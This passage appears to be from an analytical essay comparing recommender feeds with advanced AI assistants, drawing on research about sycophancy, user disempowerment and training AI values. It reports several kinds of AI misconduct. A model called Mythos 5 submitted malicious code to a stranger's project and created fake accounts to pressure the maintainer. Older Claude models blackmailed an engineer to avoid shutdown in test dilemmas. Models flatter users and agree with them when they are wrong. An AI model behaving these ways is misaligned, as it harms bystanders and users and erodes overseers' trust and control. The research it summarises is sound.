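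To find out whether people liked these conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table combines their results with the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs of actual distortion |
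| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

The pattern in the last two rows resembles the gap between what people click on and what they later regret. People approve of an assistant telling them what to do until they have done it. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

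But part of this reversal comes from the method. The researchers could see only what people wrote, so they often relied on expressions of regret to identify people who had acted against their own values. People who have just written that they regret taking advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The study also compares different conversations instead of following the same people from approval to regret, so it shows that some people regret what they did with Claude's help, but not how often approval turns into regret. People who act on advice may never mention it again, whether they are pleased with it or privately regret it.

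The first row is more troubling for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by asking people later. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, and most showed no regret. They resemble Bob, the man in Carroll, Foote and colleagues' example who wants more conspiracy theories after an AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. A rating collected a month later would reflect the changed beliefs. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight could help with angry messages, but it would do little for people like Bob.

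None of this establishes that the assistant caused the harm, since people who are already suspicious or isolated may seek out such conversations. Experiments are better evidence of causation. Cheng and colleagues had people discuss real conflicts in their lives with sycophantic AI models, and Sharma and colleagues report that these conversations made people less willing to repair the relationship. According to Anderson and colleagues, sycophantic models also made people more dependent on the models.

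If Joan never makes up with her sister, the sister loses something too, but nobody asked her to rate the reply. Even a perfect measure of Joan's satisfaction would not account for her sister's loss.

### Would a preference model discourage it?

Raw thumbs-up ratings seem to reward the wrong thing, but developers don't have to train on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

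They prepared 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, for example by asking it to make a moral judgment for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of candidates. As the sets grew, disempowering replies should have become more common among those picked if the preference model favoured them, and rarer if it discouraged them.

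Neither happened to any great extent. The preference model sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a better one was available, so it can't be relied on to prevent such replies. But it also didn't show the strong preference for them that users' ratings would suggest. Training for honesty and harmlessness may have partly offset the effect of user approval. The result is approximate because the AI grader sometimes classified near-identical replies differently. Choosing among 32 replies is also much weaker optimization than a full training run.

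### Do people want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation for the high ratings, that people may have a robust desire to defer. This is the argument from revealed preference again, and the transcripts give it some support. Users asked "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer without much resistance, so they weren't passive victims of manipulation.

Deferring isn't always a mistake. Patients defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues don't count someone as disempowered for losing the ability to navigate by the stars once they have GPS. If Joan finds it exhausting to write to her landlord and would happily let an assistant do it for the rest of her life, the assistant is serving her well. Writing to her sister might be different, but only because of what Joan cares about, which the assistant may not know.

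Some people also want agreement for reasons an outsider could easily dismiss. Noshin and colleagues found that flattery irritated many users, but that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. They conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be misguided. Their evidence is forum posts, which show that some people valued the support but not whether it helped them. In the same discussions, one user with health anxiety described asking for illness statistics, receiving them without question and becoming more anxious.

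People evidently want to defer to an assistant sometimes. But a thumbs-up looks the same whether someone has sensibly handed over a chore or has stopped thinking about a decision that matters to them. The assistant can ask which it is, but if the question annoys people, training on approval gives it little reason to ask.

### Where the pressure comes from

If people generally prefer agreement, training on their choices should produce flattery fairly reliably. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices between replies. They also used it to assess whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic.

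The three collections differ in who chose between the replies. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared replies from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four replies, for a project meant to capture diverse values.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
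| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between "more" and "less" | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap when a factual claim was right | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was wrong | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

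Overall, the preference for agreement was modest, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery. But the last row shows an alarming exception in Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured replies that took the user's side when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, as Joan might be about her sister. In the same kind of case, annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured replies that didn't take the user's side.

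The pressure on an assistant to agree with users depends on whom a company asks, what it asks about and how it words the question, so there may be no single human preference for agreement that every assistant has to learn. Companies can change all three, for example by checking for cases where raters reward unwarranted agreement and giving those cases less weight.

These modest averages could still lead to larger effects, because training can exaggerate a small but consistent tendency. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined these choices without training a model on them, so they can't say how much of the tendency would remain after training.

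They did train models on another source of feedback, AI judges that score replies against written criteria. They asked a language model to write criteria for attractive values such as empathy and supportiveness. The request didn't mention agreement, but some of the criteria rewarded it. The supportiveness criteria favoured replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony criteria favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

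For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained one small model on criteria that emphasized the value and another on criteria that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models in the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% in the second group. The difference was small, but it grew throughout training and appeared for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Companies therefore can't prevent sycophancy just by replacing users' approval with a list of admirable qualities, because a scoring rule written to reward supportiveness can end up rewarding agreement.

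### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents about how their assistants should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its document, the Model Spec, around five values: a model should follow what people actually intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency and take care in its work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as they take on situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

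*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the passage closest to the problem with feeds, in which OpenAI warns against two opposite errors. One is optimizing for immediate approval, which fails people when they most need the model's abilities. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's.

OpenAI says the model should consider how a person might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and raise such points when appropriate. Its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can help that user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz describes this as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

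Under this rule, the assistant would tell Joan that she might regret the message in the morning, but would help if she still wanted to send it. This is a sensible way to handle reflective preferences that nobody can observe. The assistant uses a guess about what Joan would want on reflection to decide what to mention, but leaves the choice to her. This avoids much of Infante and colleagues' objection to planners who overrule people in the name of their own better judgment. The assistant still has some influence, because it chooses which considerations to raise and when.

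According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on rules. In the 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it doesn't want Claude to encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is good for them. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is engaging, and considers it important whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude.

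Anderson and colleagues go further and propose that companies offer at least one mode that they train for long-term well-being and evaluate by outcomes such as less regret and steady progress toward goals. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it. Making the mode optional guards against paternalism, but few people change optional settings in feeds, and those who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant also gains little commercially from advice that ends the conversation.

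### Whether the models comply

凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but gives no figures in its summary of the Claude study. The same summary reports that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The two trends are compatible, because people may have begun to confide in Claude more, or different people may have started to leave ratings. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

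Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models across companies, giving them more than 3,000 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. When the models had no information about the user, the rate at which they gave in ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. All of the companies want people to like their products, so a range this wide suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. However, the test used single messages from invented people, so it is weak evidence of how often real users receive such replies.

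The models also tended to give in more often to users who were less willing to hear disagreement. On average, they gave in 14% of the time when the message signalled that the user was open to being wrong, and 34.2% of the time when it signalled the opposite.

Another part of the experiment bears on the hope that a system will serve people better once it knows them. The researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, as an assistant with memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of about 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user.

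## Whether a far more capable AI would repeat the pattern

X's ranking model predicts how likely Joan is to like, reply to or report each post, and a formula adds up the predictions. The calculation can't account for her having opened the app to fix a brake or having to be up at six. Its failures may therefore be strong evidence about narrow predictors but only weak evidence about an AI that understands people.

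A far more capable AI could work out Joan's goals from what she says and does, and ask her when it wasn't sure. It would also know a lot about the mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that inferring what people want from their behaviour requires some assumption about those mistakes, and human writing is full of such assumptions. A system trained on thousands of stories about angry messages has good reason to expect Joan to regret hers. Its assumptions might be wrong, but they would have to be very bad to be less accurate than assuming that Joan wants whatever she watches.

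Developers can also tell such a system in words what to serve. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a central part in Claude's training (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). A click predictor could not have followed written guidance about good character. If feeds fail people mainly by misreading them, a system that understands people well should fail them much less.

### Knowing what people want without serving it

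That argument holds only if a system that understands what people would endorse also aims at it. A good con artist understands people and uses that understanding to exploit them, and the company in the earlier example used its complete knowledge of its users to keep them just short of quitting.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found a model whose conduct didn't follow its own judgements. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's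 software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the situation. When asked, after about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but when allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run even after 16. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO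 NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25.

Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

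Joan says she wants canals but watches shouting drivers, so a platform that only asks her will be wrong about what she does. Developers can make the same mistake if they only ask a model about its values. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help much either. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. An AI trying to serve people's reflective preferences would have many opportunities to reason this way, because it could nearly always find some argument that Joan, deep down, wants whatever is easiest to provide.

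The model attacked a bystander rather than someone it was meant to serve, and the follow-up took place in simulations, so this case is not evidence that an AI would give its users more of what they want than is good for them. But it does undermine the assumption that a model will act on what it can correctly say.

A more capable system can also do more damage with the same wrong target. Suppose a system scores one point for each hour of Joan's week that it moves from things nobody measures, such as sleep and time with her sister, to entertainment, which it can measure. The first few hours do her good, but further hours harm her. To use an invented formula, moving x hours changes her real well-being by 6x − x². A weak system that can move only two hours leaves her 8 points better off. A powerful one that moves eight hours leaves her 16 points worse off, while its own score is four times as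 high. Someone who tested only the weak system would conclude that the target was fine.

### Whether trained values carry over

Much therefore depends on whether training can give a system aims that it keeps in situations its developers never tried. Some of the best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional dilemmas, older Claude models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of material and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

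| Training material | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- |
| None of the extra material | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging, because in those conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This material achieved the same result as a set of examples 28 times larger, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Explanations seem to have mattered more than examples. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose back to 19%.

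Training on dilemmas like those in the tests gave less reassuring results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after this training, so the blackmail test alone could not distinguish it from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. But Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because nearly all the safety training was chat, so it didn't carry over to tasks where the model used tools. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may likewise work less well in long, difficult tasks than in answering questions, though they didn't test this. Anthropic says it has used the newer methods on every model since Opus 4.5. That presumably includes Mythos 5, so the methods evidently leave gaps.

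*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained models on different documents about the values the models should have, then gave them identical training in how to behave. The models could generalize to different values depending on the documents, so the same good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one set of values. This resembles the problem of inferring Joan's wants from her evening, except that here people are inferring an AI's values from its behaviour.

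Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, offer evidence that a far more capable AI might avoid the pattern. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could improve their methods only because each failure already had a benchmark, and nobody has a benchmark for whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their life with an AI in it.

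Researchers working on this problem don't consider it solved. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes a wrong aim harder to spot. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

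One reason for that combination is that nobody can safely test the cases that matter most. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs", and wants the AI's motivations to hold up even there. Feeds have never been in such a situation, so their record is no evidence of how an AI would behave in one.

Reliable training would have drawbacks as well as benefits if the aim were wrong. In the thought experiment about the preference-satisfying AI, the builders fully succeed in making a system that gives people what they currently want. Better generalization would make the system pursue that aim more consistently.

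### What work on feeds can teach

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon propose using feeds to practice on these difficulties. They argue that making recommenders serve users' considered wishes would also help with aligning advanced AI, because the two share several technical problems. Both kinds of system have to withstand manipulation, for example, and make the most of scarce, thoughtful human feedback. Feeds are already under attack from intelligence agencies and from companies gaming search results. Since billions of people use feeds, researchers would find out quickly which ideas fail.

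Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for feeds would solve 1 to 10% of the problem for advanced AI, though Vendrov noted very low confidence that the figures meant anything. On one of the problems they saw as common to both, understanding values expressed in ordinary language, advances in general-purpose AI have since helped feeds rather than the reverse. Researchers now use general-purpose language models to improve feeds, as Popowski and colleagues did with their interviews. The argument has held up better for lessons about people. What platforms have learned about which questions to ask, and how rarely people use controls, should be useful to anyone building an AI that has to find out what people want.

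The essay also lists ways success could backfire. If feeds became pleasant and trustworthy, people might hand more decisions to AI, and the techniques behind the good feeds might stop working in more capable systems. A system that can reduce users' anger can also increase it. A partly successful system might be harder to criticize than a bad one, for instance if it reduced justified anger about a government's failures in a disaster.

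Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, commented on the essay that he was "pretty unconvinced" that feeds were a major problem, though he wasn't convinced that they weren't. The essay's evidence of harm was four links: two news articles, a paper about what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and one link about phones and cognitive capacity. Shah added that anyone whose real concern was advanced AI should work on that directly. Vendrov accepted that the evidence was weak but replied that some changes, such as optimizing for people's considered judgements in hindsight, would do good even if feeds weren't causing a particular problem.

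Shah answered that such changes could go badly. A company might train a feed on people's considered judgements but be unable to afford enough of them. The feed might then learn that it is good to encourage people to do what they want, and recommend posts encouraging suicide to suicidal people. Or the judges might reject all the "unvirtuous fun" and leave a feed nobody enjoys. Shah meant these as reasons not to tinker with feeds, but they apply at least as well to a powerful AI trained on people's considered judgements. Someone who doubts that today's feeds do much harm could therefore still worry about a system built to correct them.

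The central worry about advanced AI is that it will deliberately make plans in situations it hasn't met before, and Shah also objected that recommenders don't do this. Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of them use reinforcement learning and can produce new sequences of actions to reach a goal. Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked in the past, with possible exceptions like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. If Shah is right, feeds are poor evidence about whether an advanced AI would scheme to change people. They are still decent evidence about whether it would misread what people want, because a system can do that without planning.

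Participants in a forum discussion (Grimes 2020, *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*) had a similar disagreement. Pablo Stafforini thought that many of the effects attributed to social media were terrible but didn't threaten humanity's future. Stefan Schubert pointed to studies suggesting that people exaggerate the dangers of fake news and echo chambers, but admitted not knowing the literature well. Lê Nguyên Hoang countered that a system's power can't be inferred from its purpose, and that companies had put more money and computing power into recommenders than into GPT-3, then a leading language model. Linch replied that a general AI can by definition do everything a recommender can and more, so the case for fearing it may be stronger. Events have since favoured Linch's view, because the system that tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software was a language model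 rather than a recommender.

### Six differences

The table compares feeds with a far more capable AI that aims to give people what they want. The last two columns are judgements. "Repeat" means that people get what they respond to at the expense of what they would endorse.

| | Feed | Far more capable AI | Effect of the difference | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the user | Predicts reactions from past behaviour | Can infer goals, ask about them and take instructions | A repeat is less likely | High |
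| What it optimizes | A formula whose weights a company sets | Whatever aims its training produced | Could go either way | Low |
| Range of actions | Chooses among existing posts | Can make things and act in the world | A repeat would do more damage | High |
| Influence over wants | Brief exposure, small measured effects | Long conversations with people who want advice | A repeat is more likely, and harder to notice | Moderate |
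| Competition | A few large platforms that people join because others have | Several rivals, or one dominant system | Could go either way | Low |
| The user's power to leave | Closing the app | Possibly giving up most of modern life | A repeat would last longer | Moderate |

The capable AI's clearest advantage is knowing more about what people want. Some doubt remains because, as Infante and colleagues argue, people may not have settled wants for an AI to discover. But Joan does have some, such as not wanting to be tired at work, and an AI that talked to her would learn that sooner than a feed would.

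It is much harder to predict what the system would optimize. A company can directly change the weight its feed gives to a reply, but a trained model contains no comparable number for the weight it gives to Joan's sleep. Developers write down what they intend, train the model on it and test the result. This may work far better than a weighted sum of clicks, or it may produce something nobody intended. Even perfect training wouldn't be enough, because an AI faithful to Joan's original wants would have the reward lock-in problem and would best satisfy those wants by keeping her from discovering Italian.

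A feed can only choose from what people have posted, while an AI that can write the clips, book the holidays and negotiate with the landlord has many more ways to raise whatever score it pursues. A participant called ofer in Grimes's discussion considered feeds unusually powerful already, because Facebook's could show any post to any of three billion people. The AI's wider range of actions would also let it do much more good if it were well directed, so this difference affects the size of a failure more than its probability.

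AI's influence over what people want is likely to grow, because people scroll past a feed but go to an assistant for advice and often take it. An openly persuasive conversation moved opinions much further than weeks of covert argument, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. James Banks, another participant in the 2020 discussion, imagined algorithms changing people's preferences until they freely choose lives that reflective people today would consider bad. He expected a slow, more or less consensual change that people could "sleep through", rather than a sudden disaster. This is speculation, and an AI could use the same influence to help people develop, but if it went wrong, the people affected would be the least likely to object.

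Competition could help if people can tell a better assistant from a worse one. Vendrov and Nixon asked why no company has made a fortune from a feed that serves people's considered wishes, if such feeds are valuable. They answered that the research is hard and its benefits spread to everyone, so companies underinvest until someone proves it profitable. Meta's survey-trained ranking, which raised both ratings and engagement, fits that account. However, companies may compete on what people notice and approve of in the first week, and nobody can say how many rivals there will be. In the 2020 discussion, ofer expected the top capabilities to stay in a few hands.

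### Leaving when the alternatives get worse

Users who quit tell a platform that something is wrong, even if they do so late and without explanation. The potato-chip model can show how that signal disappears. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not a forecast.

The very moreish feed has v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0.9. Its 19-item visits are each worth 15 to the user, which isn't enough to keep a user whose best alternative is worth 1 per item. Now suppose the alternative gets worse while the feed stays the same.

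| Value of the alternative, per item | The same time elsewhere | The visit | Net welfare | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | 15 | −4 | Quits |
| 0.79 | 15 | 15 | 0 | Doesn't mind either way |
| 0.75 | 14.25 | 15 | +0.75 | Stays |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 15 | +5.5 | Stays |

The switch comes at 15/19, or about 0.79. Below that, the user stays and is right to, although the visit is worth 4 less than the same evening used to be. By the model's measure of welfare, the feed now helps the user instead of harming them, even though the feed itself has not improved. As in the example of lonelier evenings, the feed could also get somewhat worse without the user leaving.

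A video app has only limited control over what else Joan could be doing, but a far more capable AI might supply most of her alternatives. If she gave up the clips for Italian lessons, the same system might teach them, and it would record her as a satisfied customer who had changed activities. Her alternatives to the AI could also get worse without any sabotage, because people who rely on it for years may lose touch with the friends, or forget the skills, that once made an evening without it worthwhile.

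The signal also weakens when a system does a great deal of good. If the alternative is back at 1 and v doubles to 3, a visit is worth 30. The user is then 11 better off than elsewhere, but would be 20 better off if the same feed were not moreish. The flaw leaves the user 9 worse off, yet nobody quits over it. Similarly, an AI that prevented wars and cured diseases could have enormous flaws and sensible people would still keep using it.

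How far this would go depends on whether people could switch to an equally capable AI with different flaws, so it is only moderately certain that they would lose the ability to leave. If they couldn't switch, researchers would also have trouble measuring the damage. Experimenters could pay people to leave Facebook for a month because those people had other ways to spend their time. If everyone lived with the same AI, researchers would have no comparison group.
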